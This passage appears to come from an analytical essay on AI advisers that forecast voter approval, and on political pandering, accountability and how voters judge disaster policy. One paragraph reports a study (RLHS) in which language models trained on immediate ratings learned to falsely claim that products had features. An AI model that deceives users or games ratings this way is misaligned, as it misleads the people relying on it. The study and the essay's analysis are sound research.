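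A congruent official would not need to be so sure, because they also care about choosing the right policy in the current term. If voters follow the same rule, the official chooses the levy when s exceeds (1 + δ)/(2 + 2δq). The table compares the adviser with an official who values a second term twice as much as choosing the right policy now.

| Chance that voters learn the outcome (q) | Adviser recommends the levy if s is above | Official with δ = 2 chooses the levy if s is above |
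|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Never | 94% |
| 0.4 | Never | 83% |
| 0.5 | Never | 75% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 58% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Stanford GSB sums up the pandering politician's rule as "When in doubt, do the popular thing." If q is one half or less, the adviser recommends the popular policy even when it is certainly wrong. But the official in the table would still raise the levy at q = 0.4 if they were 90% sure that was right. As δ grows, the official's threshold approaches the adviser's. Deferring therefore has the same effect as handing the decision to someone who cares only about staying in office, so a moderately ambitious leader can end up with a much more ambitious leader's policies.

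Better evidence about the policy can reduce pandering, but only once its accuracy passes a threshold. Suppose p and q are both 0.6 and the adviser's evidence points to the right policy 80% of the time. When it points to the levy, s is 73%, which is too low, so the adviser always recommends the rebate and is right 60% of the time. If the evidence is right 90% of the time, s rises to 86%. The adviser then recommends whichever policy the evidence favours and is right 90% of the time. The threshold in this example is about 88%. Better data on voters would raise f but not s.

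An adviser can also behave as if q were low when it isn't. Suppose its developers train it to predict polls taken in the week after an announcement. Hardly anyone in those polls has seen the policy's results, so the adviser learns to predict uninformed voters' approval. If q at the coming election is 0.8 and s is 90%, a leader would win re-election 72% of the time with the levy and only 28% with the rebate. A leader who deferred to this adviser would choose the rebate and probably lose.

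In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of problem by training language models to advise shoppers who needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant could see which products had the feature, but the shopper could not. One version learned from ratings that a simulated shopper gave at the end of the conversation, and another from ratings given after a simulated purchase and its outcome. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while shoppers' actual results got worse, partly because the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

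The researchers then tried both versions on 200 people:

| What the assistant learned from | Rating out of 5 after the conversation | Rating after learning the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Anyone who judged the two only on first impressions would have slightly preferred the worse one. The river case is harder, because a town may wait decades for a flood, while a shopper can learn a television's resolution in minutes. Developers could still train an approval adviser on simulated hindsight, by asking what voters would think after seeing how a policy turned out. The result would depend on how accurately the simulation predicted both floods and opinions. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough when effects develop through many stages over a long time.

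Even if voters always learned whether a policy was right, an adviser might give bad advice. Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that people can be worse off when they observe the consequences of an expert's choice, if some errors do more harm than others. The expert then chooses the option most likely to prove right, which may not be the safest. Suppose that wrongly paying the rebate harms voters three times as much as wrongly raising the levy. Voters are better off with the levy whenever s is above 25%, but even with q at 1, the adviser won't recommend it until s is above 50%.

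### What would voters learn about the leader?

When leaders follow their own preferences, voters learn something about them from the policies they choose. With p at 0.6 and π at 0.7, a voter who sees the popular policy should raise the probability that the leader is congruent from 70% to about 78%, and one who sees the unpopular policy should lower it to about 61%. If every leader defers to the same adviser, the probability stays at 70% whichever policy voters see, because any other leader would have chosen the same one.

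Ordinary pandering also hides what leaders are like, but voters can overcome that if they learn enough about outcomes. Suppose q is 1 and leaders follow their own preferences. Voters then keep every congruent leader and replace the rest, so the second-term policy is right 91% of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7). If leaders defer in the first term, voters still learn whether the policy was right, but this reflects on the adviser, not the leader, so they have no basis for choosing between the incumbent and a challenger. A leader who returns to their own judgement in the second term is then right only 70% of the time.

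Partial deference reduces the credit leaders get for choosing the popular policy but not the blame they get for choosing the unpopular one. Suppose leaders defer to a perfect forecaster on half of all decisions, and voters can't tell which half. Choosing the popular policy then raises the probability that a leader is congruent to only about 73%, but choosing the unpopular policy still lowers it to 61%, because only a leader using their own judgement would have chosen it.

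Adding a second decision-maker can reduce pandering. *The Unelected Hand* (Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari, 2024) models a civil servant who knows the right policy and can sometimes overrule the politician, while voters see only the policy that results. If civil servants have enough influence, good politicians stop pandering, partly because winning another term gives them less control over policy. Too much influence is dangerous because some civil servants serve special interests, so a moderate amount can be best for voters. An approval-maximizing AI adviser also shapes policy out of voters' sight, but it pushes towards the popular choice.

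Losing the information in leaders' decisions also weakens the case for giving elected leaders wide powers. Maskin and Tirole consider whether the law should let an official choose between two policies or hold the official to a status quo with a known value. With p at 0.6 and π at 0.7, letting a judge choose is better if the status quo is worth less than 0.70 points per term. For an elected official who doesn't pander, the cutoff is slightly higher, at 0.72, because the official's choices help voters decide whom to keep. For a leader who defers to a perfect forecaster in both terms, the cutoff drops to 0.60.

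Voters may also have trouble predicting what such a leader will do, since the leader might support the levy in March and oppose it in May because the forecast changed. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) considers whether AI summaries of what people want could replace voting, and objects that accountability requires "a persona from whom one knows what to expect".

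### Can a leader pander without knowing which policy is right?

On a strict reading of the definition, they can't. Lodato and colleagues likewise call a choice pandering only if the politician knows or believes that it is wrong, as do Morelli and Van Weelden (2011) in *Ideology and Information in Policymaking*.

This excuses some leaders too easily. A leader who doesn't open the engineers' report because it might be awkward already suspects what is in it. In Maskin and Tirole's extension, a conscientious official chooses to stay uninformed, which is a milder case. An adviser makes it easier to stay uninformed, because the leader always has a recommendation to act on.

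Sometimes the adviser has information that the leader doesn't. An adviser that forecasts approval after voters have seen a policy's results needs an estimate of s. Suppose that estimate is 80%, but the adviser recommends the rebate because q is only 0.06. The leader's office then has information that the rebate is against voters' interests, and chooses it anyway because it is popular. It seems fair to say that the office has pandered, even if nobody in it has looked at the estimate.

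A leader also chooses knowingly to defer. Suppose a leader could find out the right policy by reading the reports, but defers on questions where p is 0.6 because deferring wins elections. This leader doesn't know which policies will be wrong, but does know that about four in ten will be. Choosing that rule is pandering, even if no single decision made under it is.

A different leader could adopt the same rule for a good reason. Suppose the popular policy has an 80% chance of being right (p = 0.8), and the best evidence the leader can get is right 70% of the time. When that evidence favors the unpopular policy, the popular one still has a 63% chance of being right. A leader who cared only about voters' interests would follow public opinion here, and an accurate forecast would help them do it. Telling these two leaders apart requires knowing what evidence each could have had and why each chose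 to defer.

### If voters know about the adviser

If voters discover that every leader defers, choosing the popular policy is no longer a sign that a leader is on their side, so they have no reason to reward it. Leaders then have less to gain from deferring, and the adviser's forecasts may be wrong if they rely on how voters behaved before they found out.

In Maskin and Tirole's model, a few officials who ignore public opinion are enough to make voters suspicious of an unpopular choice. The same could happen here if a few leaders ignored the adviser, but only if the forecasts were very accurate. If 5% of leaders follow their own preferences and the adviser misidentifies the popular policy 10% of the time, most unpopular choices result from the adviser's mistakes. Seeing one should lower the probability that the leader is congruent only from 70% to 68%, a drop that a good speech might easily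 offset.

If voters can also see which leaders defer, leaders who agree with the popular policy have a reason to announce that they decided for themselves. Voters would then start to suspect that leaders who defer are hiding disagreement with the public. But a leader who disagreed could avoid suspicion by paying the rebate without consulting the adviser, then claiming to believe in it. Leaders might therefore respond to publicity by pandering in the ordinary way instead of deferring.

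A leader known for deferring might also find it harder to stop. In Morelli and Van Weelden's model, voters who see an unpopular choice ask whether the politician has learned something important or simply has different values. They suspect different values more when they think the politician knows little that they don't. Better-informed voters can therefore cause more pandering, sometimes enough to leave all voters worse off. A leader who has deferred for three years has given voters little sign of knowing more than they do. If the leader then reads the engineers' report and raises the levy, voters may well suspect the leader's motives.

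People who know that policy follows polls may answer pollsters differently. *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling* (Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani, 2008) describes a model by Morgan and Stocken in which each citizen has a little evidence about the best policy. In a small poll, people with fairly similar views answer honestly, because a false answer might move policy further than they want. In a large poll, each answer moves policy only slightly, so people with strong leanings follow those leanings regardless of their evidence. A moderate leader can still learn the truth from people near the centre, but an adviser that took every answer at face value would get a biased result.

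This is a bigger problem for deciding the size of the levy than for choosing between the levy and the rebate. When there are only two options and the leader is sure to follow the poll, the poll is in effect a referendum. Bernhardt and colleagues report that people reveal some of what they know when they vote in a referendum, even when they could not credibly reveal anything in an ordinary poll.

Some leaders might ignore good advice because it is public. *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* finds that decision-makers who care about their reputations contradict public information and other people's recommendations too often, and that some refuse to consult advisers even when advice is free. A leader who defies a published forecast and turns out to be right looks more capable than one who follows it. An adviser who cares only about the outcome may anticipate this and adjust the recommendation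 to compensate.

It may therefore be better for voters to see a decision's results than to watch it being made. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, gives an example with two equally likely situations. Able experts always recognise one but can only guess at the other, and less able experts guess at both. If the public sees only whether experts succeed, experts follow their evidence, succeed five times in eight, and reveal something about their ability. If the public also sees their choices, experts look less able whenever they follow evidence for the situation that nobody recognises reliably, so they make the same choice whatever their evidence, succeed half the time, and reveal nothing about their ability.

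## Which good policies do voters fail to reward?

Voters can judge leaders on results only if they see the results, remember them on election day and credit the right government. In the models, q represents all three conditions together. Evidence from real elections suggests that q varies a great deal across kinds of policy.

### Relief and preparedness

The US federal government spends money on natural disasters before and after they happen. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared how voters respond to the two kinds of spending, using data from 3,141 counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose, allowing for the county's usual vote, the damage it suffered and the national result that year.

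Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness, which included flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote.

Voters ignored disaster preparedness even though it worked. Counties that got more of it suffered less damage later, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in all. These estimates are imprecise. The standard error implies a range of roughly $3 to $27 for the total, though even $3 would be a good return. The estimates are also averages for the projects the government chose, so additional projects might prevent less damage per dollar. Despite the estimated benefits of preparedness, the government spent nearly sixteen times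 as much on relief from 1985 to 2004.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters fail to reward spending on disaster preparedness. Voters ignored even projects that began and ended within one president's term, which counts against the idea that they credit long projects to the wrong president. Spending in the year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years, which counts against the idea that voters care only about that last year. Voters also rewarded large projects no more than small ones, although large projects should be easier to notice. The best-supported explanation is that voters reward money they receive themselves. Relief paid directly to people, such as farmers who had lost crops, won votes, while relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so these data can't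 show whether voters would reward a grant for flood-proofing their own house.

On disaster policy, Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Gilens, Mendelberg and Short disagree in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). They surveyed about 3,000 American adults in 2021 and ran a second survey in 2023. When people had to choose, 69% preferred prevention and 20% relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Most still wanted more prevention when it meant higher taxes, and many brought it up before the researchers mentioned it. Respondents also rewarded candidates more for prevention than for relief.

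Both findings could be right. Healy and Malhotra measured votes, not what people wanted. People can want flood banks and still give a president no credit for building them, because they usually don't hear about it. Prevention rarely makes the news, whereas relief follows a disaster that is already in the news. A survey that describes a candidate's record supplies the information that was missing in the election. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise their work on prevention.

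Choosing between imaginary candidates is easy, and the 2021 respondents were not a random sample of Americans. But Gilens and colleagues also found that real ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as others. An earlier survey they discuss asked people to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief, and the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. In Healy and Malhotra's figures, preparedness got about 6% of actual spending.

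An approval-maximizing adviser would recommend flood banks if it learned from polls about prevention, but it would have no reason to if it learned from how votes for presidents had changed after spending on prevention.

Information may not be enough if voters don't trust the government. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models politicians who have private information about their own motives. Fully rational voters in this model know that their leaders spend too little on prevention, but re-elect them at very high rates anyway. Real voters may likewise fear that money meant for a distant benefit will go to politicians' friends.

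A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. By January 2005, experts were calling the levees in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that summer. In 2006, 64% of California voters chose to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. Support was 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not protect.

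In New Orleans itself, interest in flood protection faded quickly. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The second figure counts only first choices, which exaggerates the fall but probably doesn't account for most of it. After an earlier storm, Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government began improving the levees and planned to finish by 1978. It later moved the date to 1991, then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina hit.

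### The last year counts most

In US presidential elections, growth in the election year affects the result far more than growth over the whole term. Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, used surveys and experiments to find out why. They found that voters mean to judge the whole term but don't have the figures. As Lenz explained in an article for YouGov, governments and the media rarely report how much incomes have grown since a president took office, and voters don't keep track. So voters judge the last year instead, without realising it. People make the same substitution when they rate a colonoscopy by how much it hurt at the end. When Healy and Lenz gave people the cumulative figures, they stopped giving the election year extra weight.

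Suppose incomes grow by 3% a year for three years under one president and then stop growing. Under another, they stay flat for three years and then grow by 3% in the fourth. People end up about 9% better off under the first president and 3% under the second, but voters who look only at the last year prefer the second. Lenz (2014), in *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth*, says that Americans therefore choose their president largely "by the toss of a coin".

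Leaders can also try to influence the economy in the year before an election. In 1971 and 1972, President Nixon pressed the chair of the Federal Reserve to stimulate the economy before the election. He won in a landslide, and high inflation followed. An AI adviser whose forecasts stopped at election day would have had good reason to recommend the same thing.

*More Misinformed than Myopic*, a study of the 2012 presidential election, challenges the view that voters are short-sighted. It found that voters were no more accurate about the recent economy than about the economy over the longer run. Asking them about one period or the other had no consistent effect on whether they held the president to account. The study covers only one election, and its findings give little reason to trust approval as a measure of results, since they suggest that voters misjudge both periods.

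Real elections are complicated, so researchers can usually explain a finding in more than one way. Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz avoided this problem in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making* (2012) by using a simple game with an "allocator" in place of the politician. Participants received a series of payments that depended partly on the allocator, then chose whether to keep that allocator or get a new one. The researchers told them to weigh all past payments equally and gave them a financial reason to do so.

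Participants still made three mistakes. They gave too much weight to recent payments if they learned about the election only shortly before it. They let the result of an unrelated lottery affect their choice. And they gave recent payments more weight when the researchers' wording drew attention to them. Games like this leave out parties, newspapers and rival candidates, any of which might correct such mistakes or make them worse. But participants made these mistakes even though they had far less to keep track of than voters do.

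### Sharks and storms

The lottery experiment illustrates on a small scale what Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels have claimed about real elections, that voters punish leaders for bad times even when the leaders could have done nothing about them. Their best-known example is from the summer of 1916, when sharks killed four people on the New Jersey coast. Resorts there had vacancy rates of 75% in high season, and critics blamed President Wilson for not solving the problem. Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, report that Wilson's vote that November fell by about 3 percentage points, compared with the rest of the state, in the four counties that depended on beach tourism.

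Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections*, collected data on all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States from 1872 to 2012. On average, an attack lowered the vote for the president's party by half a percentage point in the county where it happened, but this estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They also found that the New Jersey result became smaller and less certain when they made other reasonable choices about which counties to include and how to classify them.

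Achen and Bartels reply that they never claimed shark attacks in general affect elections. They expect voters to punish a president only when an event costs people money and somebody explicitly blames the president for it, which they think is rare for shark attacks. They also object to some of the choices Fowler and Hall call reasonable, such as counting every coastal county as a beach county, including Hudson County, whose waterfront was docks and warehouses. These are fair points, and they make the 97 attacks weak evidence about 1916.

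Another of Fowler and Hall's tests poses a harder problem for Achen and Bartels. They compared coastal and inland counties in nearly 600 state results from presidential elections in which there had been no shark attack. In 32% of them, the difference was at least as large as in New Jersey, and in 27% it was statistically significant, when chance alone should produce about 5%. Achen and Bartels answer that coastal counties differ from inland ones for many political reasons, and that this doesn't show the sharks had no effect. That is true, but it makes a significant difference much weaker evidence of a shark effect. Even if a real effect were certain to produce a significant result, finding one should raise the odds of a real effect less than fourfold, compared with twentyfold if only 5% of such comparisons were false alarms.

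Researchers were still arguing about the case ten years after Achen and Bartels's book came out, in articles such as *Beaches or Boarding* (2026). The broader claim depends more on other evidence, such as Achen and Bartels's finding that voters punished the party in power for droughts and wet spells most of the time across the whole twentieth century, though the size of the effect varied a lot.

Even if voters react to such events, they may have good reason to. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018) point out in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that leaders affect how much damage a hurricane does, even though they don't cause it, so voters can learn from the damage how well their leader prepared. Suppose voters think there is a two-thirds chance that their leader is good at preparing and a one-half chance that the challenger is. With no storm, they learn nothing and keep the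 leader. A storm shows them which kind of leader they have, and they vote out the bad ones. A researcher would find that leaders always win where there was no storm but only 67% of the time where there was one. Voters would seem to be blaming leaders for the weather, even though they were using the best information they had.

Storms can also help leaders. If voters think the leader has only a one-third chance of being good, they will elect the challenger unless a storm shows them otherwise.

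Whether disasters should affect votes depends on how much voters learn from them. In the general model, an outcome equals (quality − severity)^k plus luck, where k determines how severity changes the difference that a good leader makes. Suppose a good leader's quality is 1.5 and a poor one's is 1. If k is 1, the difference between their average outcomes is 0.5 however severe the disaster is, so voters can subtract the damage and the disaster should not affect the election. If k is one half, the difference grows from 0.22 with no disaster to 0.71 when severity is 1, so voters learn more from a bad disaster. If k is 1.5, the difference shrinks from 0.84 to 0.35 and they learn less. Researchers therefore can't conclude that voters are irrational just because disasters change votes, unless they also know something like k. But this defence doesn't cover the lottery in the experiment, because participants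 learned nothing about the allocator from winning it.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter to a leader choosing a policy, because a drought that lowers approval by three points under every policy doesn't change which policy gets more approval. The drought could still mislead the AI adviser. If the adviser were trained on past elections, it would have thousands of county results but only a few dozen presidential terms, and over so few terms good luck can look like good policy. Fowler and Hall's 600 comparisons show how often a real difference in votes is unrelated to the event a researcher is studying.

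### Sorting policies by when and where their benefits appear

The adviser's more serious errors come from differences between policies. Suppose by the date of the forecast voters have noticed a share *a* of a policy's benefits and a share *c* of its costs. The policy is good for them if its benefits exceed its costs. But if approval depends only on what voters have noticed, the policy raises approval only if its benefits exceed *c*/*a* times its costs.

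If voters notice half of the costs but only a tenth of the benefits, the adviser will reject a policy unless it is worth five times what it costs. If they notice 90% of the benefits and 30% of the costs, the adviser will accept a policy that costs nearly three times what it is worth. When voters notice the same share of both, the adviser gets the answer right even if that share is small, so approval can be a reasonable guide on matters that people hardly follow.

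Healy and Malhotra's results, together with the evidence on the election-year economy, suggest which way the adviser would err on different kinds of policy. The first row is the simplest case, and the others are inferences from that evidence:

| Policy | When the benefit arrives | Who notices it | What the adviser would recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more frequent bus service | Within weeks | Passengers, every day | About the right amount |
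| Disaster payments to households | Soon after the disaster | Each household that is paid | Too much, compared with prevention |
| Clearing debris after a disaster | Soon after the disaster | The whole town, but nobody gets a payment | Too little |
| Airport security after an attack | If it stops another attack | Few people, though every passenger sees the checks | Possibly too much |
| Economic stimulus before an election | Before the vote, with inflation later | Most people | Too much |
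| Flood banks | In the next flood, perhaps decades later | Few people, even if the banks hold | Too little |

Approval matches voters' interests most closely in the first row. People use these services often, can compare them with last year's, and know whom to thank or blame, and the costs arrive at about the same time as the benefits. A leader who followed approval forecasts on bus timetables, rubbish collection or passport office waiting times would probably serve people well.

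Airport security is different because passengers see the effort but not the result. Healy and Malhotra mention it as a kind of preparedness that governments certainly don't neglect, and suggest that governments may do too much of it. An adviser might well favour prevention that is conspicuous enough, such as a new flood wall in the town centre, over a cheaper and more effective reservoir upstream.

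Governments can also make useful prevention more visible. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses and community leaders. From 1996 to 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in those communities' counties than elsewhere. The government chose the communities, so they may have differed from others in other ways, and Healy and Malhotra treat the result as only suggestive. But the difference is larger than the one they estimated for a tenfold increase in disaster relief.

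### The river towns

The rebate goes straight to each household, like a disaster payment. The levy is just as visible, but what it pays for is in the bottom row of the table. Under the earlier forecasts, the adviser would switch from the rebate to the levy at a horizon of nearly six years. Those forecasts were based on the assumptions that voters would give the government full credit when the flood banks held and would never forget a flood, neither of which looks safe.

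When the banks hold, voters can't see the flooding they prevented. Suppose voters give the government no credit for this, so that approval after the levy stays at 44% whether or not the river rises, but still punish a government that paid the rebate and let the towns flood. The levy's forecast approval then exceeds the rebate's only when the chance of a flood by the forecast horizon passes 36%, which takes about eleven years.

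Forgetting does more harm. Suppose voters give full credit again but stop thinking about a flood after two years. Only a flood in the last two years can affect approval, however far ahead the adviser looks, and the chance of one is about 8%. The adviser would recommend the levy only if that chance reached 21%, so it never does. The chance that voters have learned the outcome and still remember it also stays far below the 1/(2q) threshold. A longer horizon helps only if voters remember a flood for nearly six years.

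The adviser would also plan to send money to the households affected by the flood. Paying the rebate now and relief later would give voters two payments they can see, but it would not prevent the damage.

The survey evidence gives some reason to think the levy could be more popular to begin with. Nicholas Short, who co-wrote the prevention study, told Georgia Tech that voters are unlikely to punish such spending if it isn't wasteful, has support from both parties, and comes with an explanation of the losses it would prevent. Suppose publishing the engineers' report, or briefing people before asking for their views as deliberative polls do, raised the levy's pre-flood approval from 44% to 50%. If nothing else changed, the levy would need only a 6.25% chance of a flood to overtake the rebate. The adviser would then recommend it at any horizon longer than about nineteen months, even if voters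 forgot every flood after two years.

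## What have politicians done when they knew what voters wanted?

In the formal models, a leader who badly wants to stay in office and knows which policy is popular will choose it even when it is wrong. Leaders have had good information about public opinion for decades. American presidents were commissioning private polls in the 1960s, and researchers can now read some of those polls alongside the memos that discussed them. This record only partly fits the models, because presidents often studied the polls closely and then did what they had already planned.

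### Polls for choosing words

Jacobs and Shapiro, in *Politicians Don't Pander*, argue that American leaders now use polls mostly for "crafted talk". A leader first settles on a policy that party activists and other supporters want. Pollsters then test which words and arguments make it sound most appealing to the public. If this works, the leader looks responsive without changing the policy. Political consultants on both sides admitted that politicians "don't use a poll to reshape a program, but to reshape your argumentation".

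Jacobs and Shapiro's main examples are President Clinton's attempt to reform health care in 1993 and 1994 and the Republican Congress that Newt Gingrich led from 1995. They conclude that in both cases leaders based policy on ideology and their allies' demands, and used polls to decide how to present it. The presentation often failed. Support for Clinton's health plan fell by about 20 percentage points between September 1993 and the following summer. Politicians can change how people see a specific proposal, for instance by getting them to think of it as "big government", but they rarely change deeper commitments such as support for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Crafted talk also works better against a proposal than for one, since opponents only have to make people nervous. Jacobs and Shapiro think leaders overestimate their persuasiveness and so take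 on unpopular policies that a more realistic politician would drop.

Clinton's impeachment is their most striking case. In 1998 and early 1999, nearly two thirds of Americans condemned his behaviour, but about as many opposed removing him from office. House Republicans impeached him anyway, even after their party lost seats in the 1998 elections. A moderate Republican who voted against impeachment risked a primary challenge and the loss of campaign donations. Newspapers were already reporting national opinion, so an AI forecast of national approval would have given that Republican no new information.

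The exceptions came shortly before presidential elections. In 1996 Clinton proposed school uniforms and supported a higher minimum wage, and Jacobs and Shapiro accept that public opinion influenced both decisions. They object to calling this pandering, a word they think politicians and commentators use to belittle governments that respond to the public. They think leaders should generally follow the public's preferences, though they allow for cases such as President Nixon's opening to China, when a leader acts first and lets the public judge the result. Whether Clinton pandered on the minimum wage depends on whether he had reason to think raising it would harm voters.

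Some crafted talk works very well. An experiment described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Neil Malhotra* used letters in which senators told people how they had voted on immigration legislation. Nearly everyone who read a plain letter could say which way the senator had voted. When the letter also included reassuring language about related issues, such as border control or visas for skilled workers, readers did little better than chance, even though the letter still stated the senator's position. Legislators can also change people's minds. Broockman and Butler found in *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?* that constituents who got letters from their legislator moved towards the legislator's view. In the models, voters always see which policy the leader chose, but if they can mistake an unpopular choice for a popular one, the leader has less reason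 to pander.

In *Who Governs?*, Druckman and Jacobs used the archives of Presidents Johnson, Nixon and Reagan to study what they did with private polls. According to MinnPost's (2015) account of the book, as private polling grew, presidents used the results to manipulate opinion rather than to find the policies with the widest support. They encouraged people to judge them on personality, and often ignored the public on issues that attracted little attention. An adviser that maximized a leader's approval might well suggest the same tactics if it could recommend things other than policies.

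Reagan's polls also show which voters his staff were watching, because his pollsters broke opinion down by income, party and religion. *Segmented Representation* (Druckman and Jacobs 2007) compared those figures with what he said in public, using all his news conferences and addresses to the nation and a random half of his other statements. His positions reflected the views of high earners, political independents, born-again Protestants and Baptists, and conservative Republicans. The match doesn't prove that these groups influenced him, since a conservative president would agree with conservative Republicans without any polling. But it does suggest that a leader using approval forecasts would first decide which voters' approval to forecast.

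A leader in this tradition would make up their own mind about the levy instead of deferring to an AI adviser, then ask the adviser which argument for it voters liked best. If the levy is the right policy, this is better for voters than pandering. But a leader who wanted to give the surplus to a friend's construction company could use the same technique.

### When the election is close

Jacobs and Shapiro allow that politicians may respond to public opinion before elections, and in 2004 Brandice Canes-Wrone and Kenneth Shotts tried to measure that responsiveness. Canes-Wrone and Shotts had already helped to build the model in which leaders pander to look competent. That model predicts pandering mainly in close races.

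Researchers examined 235 budget issues with polling data on which presidents acted between 1972 and 1999. According to Newswise, the president and the public agreed only 51% of the time. If a president can only raise or cut spending, a coin toss would match public opinion about as often. Agreement was above 90% on health, crime and Social Security, but only 32% on defence and foreign aid.

The effect of popularity depended on the calendar:

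| Next election | President's approval | As approval rises, the president becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Distant | Any level | Neither more nor less likely to choose the popular policy |
| Soon | Below 50% | More likely to choose the popular policy |
| Soon | 60% or above | Less likely to choose the popular policy |

The model predicts this pattern, and the match is more impressive because few people would have guessed the pattern without the model. If unpopular presidents simply got desperate and gave people whatever they asked for, the second row would show the opposite.

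Although the data cover 235 issues, only six sitting presidents ran for another term in those years, so the findings depend heavily on a few campaigns. The data also don't show what presidents believed, only what they proposed and what the public wanted. A president who moved towards the public in an election year may have pandered, or may have chosen that year to act on views they shared with the public. In *Who Leads Whom?*, Canes-Wrone (2005) concluded that presidents from Eisenhower to Clinton rarely catered to the public unless they already agreed with it.

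The differences between issues are somewhat reassuring, because presidents seem to follow the public most where it is most likely to be right. Shotts calls health, crime and Social Security "doorstep issues" because voters encounter them in daily life, so voters probably know more about them than about foreign aid. Flood defence is an awkward case because it becomes a doorstep issue for most households only when their homes flood.

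Rogowski's *Public Opinion and Presidents' Unilateral Policy Agendas*, which compared executive orders with public opinion from 1954 to 2018, found less evidence of an electoral cycle. Presidents issued more orders on an issue when the public became more concerned about it, especially if the issue was familiar, but neither the election calendar nor the president's popularity made a significant difference. The two studies are compatible because Rogowski mainly asks which problems presidents deal with, and a president can respond to public worry about flooding with either the levy or the rebate. Leaders may attend to the public's priorities all the time and to its preferred solutions mainly when they need votes.

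If leaders used an AI adviser in the same way, they would defer to it intermittently. A president at 52% approval in the spring before an election would have the most reason to follow its recommendations, at a time when its forecasts would cover the shortest period.

### Judges and regulators

Presidents are elected, so it is hard to know what they would have done without elections. Judges and regulators are easier to compare because some American states elect them and others appoint them.

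In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon studied 22,095 criminal cases in Pennsylvania, where trial judges periodically ask voters to keep them in office. Judges became more punitive as their elections approached, and Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of prison time to this. They reason that voters hardly ever hear about a sentence that was too long, but a lenient one makes news if the offender commits another crime.

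This is closer to direct evidence of pandering than anything in the research on presidents. A judge who gives one sentence for a crime early in the term, and a harsher one for a similar crime just before an election, can't think that both are right. If the later sentence is the better one, and voters are correcting a judge who is too soft, then the judge is too soft for most of the term and elections improve sentencing only briefly.

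Appointing officials doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to follow public opinion. In *Judicial Selection and Death Penalty Decisions*, Canes-Wrone, Tom Clark and Jason Kelly (2014) examined more than 2,000 capital cases that state supreme courts decided between 1980 and 2006. Judges who needed politicians to reappoint them responded to public opinion about as much as judges who ran in partisan elections. The pressure to uphold death sentences was greatest where judges ran without party labels, possibly because voters there had little other information about them. This pressure appeared only after interest groups began to target judges successfully over their decisions. In Maskin and Tirole's model, the official who never faces an election is a judge with a job for life, but many appointed officials don't have life tenure.

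Elections look better in the case of regulators. In *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found that states that elect their utility regulators have policies more favourable to consumers, including lower electricity prices. When a governor appoints the regulator, electricity is one issue among dozens and few people base their vote on it, so the governor can please the power companies without losing much support. Voters judge an elected regulator mainly on electricity. Responsiveness here seems to protect people from officials who would otherwise serve someone else, as Maskin and Tirole's model predicts when many officials do not share voters' interests.

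This result is open to the same doubt as the river towns example. Customers see their electricity bill every month, but they won't notice that a company has skimped on maintenance until the power fails. Low prices alone can't show whether elected regulators serve consumers well over twenty years.

### What legislators think their districts want

The officials discussed so far knew roughly what the public thought, but many officials don't. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, collected 3,765 surveys from state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. They asked these politicians what percentage of people in their district would agree with statements about issues such as abortion, immigration and guns, then compared the answers with voters' responses to a very large national survey.

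In the average district, 57% of people supported same-sex marriage, but politicians guessed 50%. About 9% wanted to abolish all federal welfare programmes, but politicians guessed 32%. Politicians underestimated support for background checks on gun buyers by about 36 percentage points. On every issue, they thought the public was more conservative than it was. Both parties made this mistake, but Republicans were off by much more, often by over 20 points.

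Some of the politicians must have been mistaken, even if others knew something that the pollsters had missed. When both parties' candidates in a district had replied, Broockman and Skovron found that the two gave different estimates of the same voters' opinions, with the Republican's again more conservative. Winning candidates made errors about as large as other candidates did, and so did candidates in very competitive districts, who had the most to gain from getting it right.

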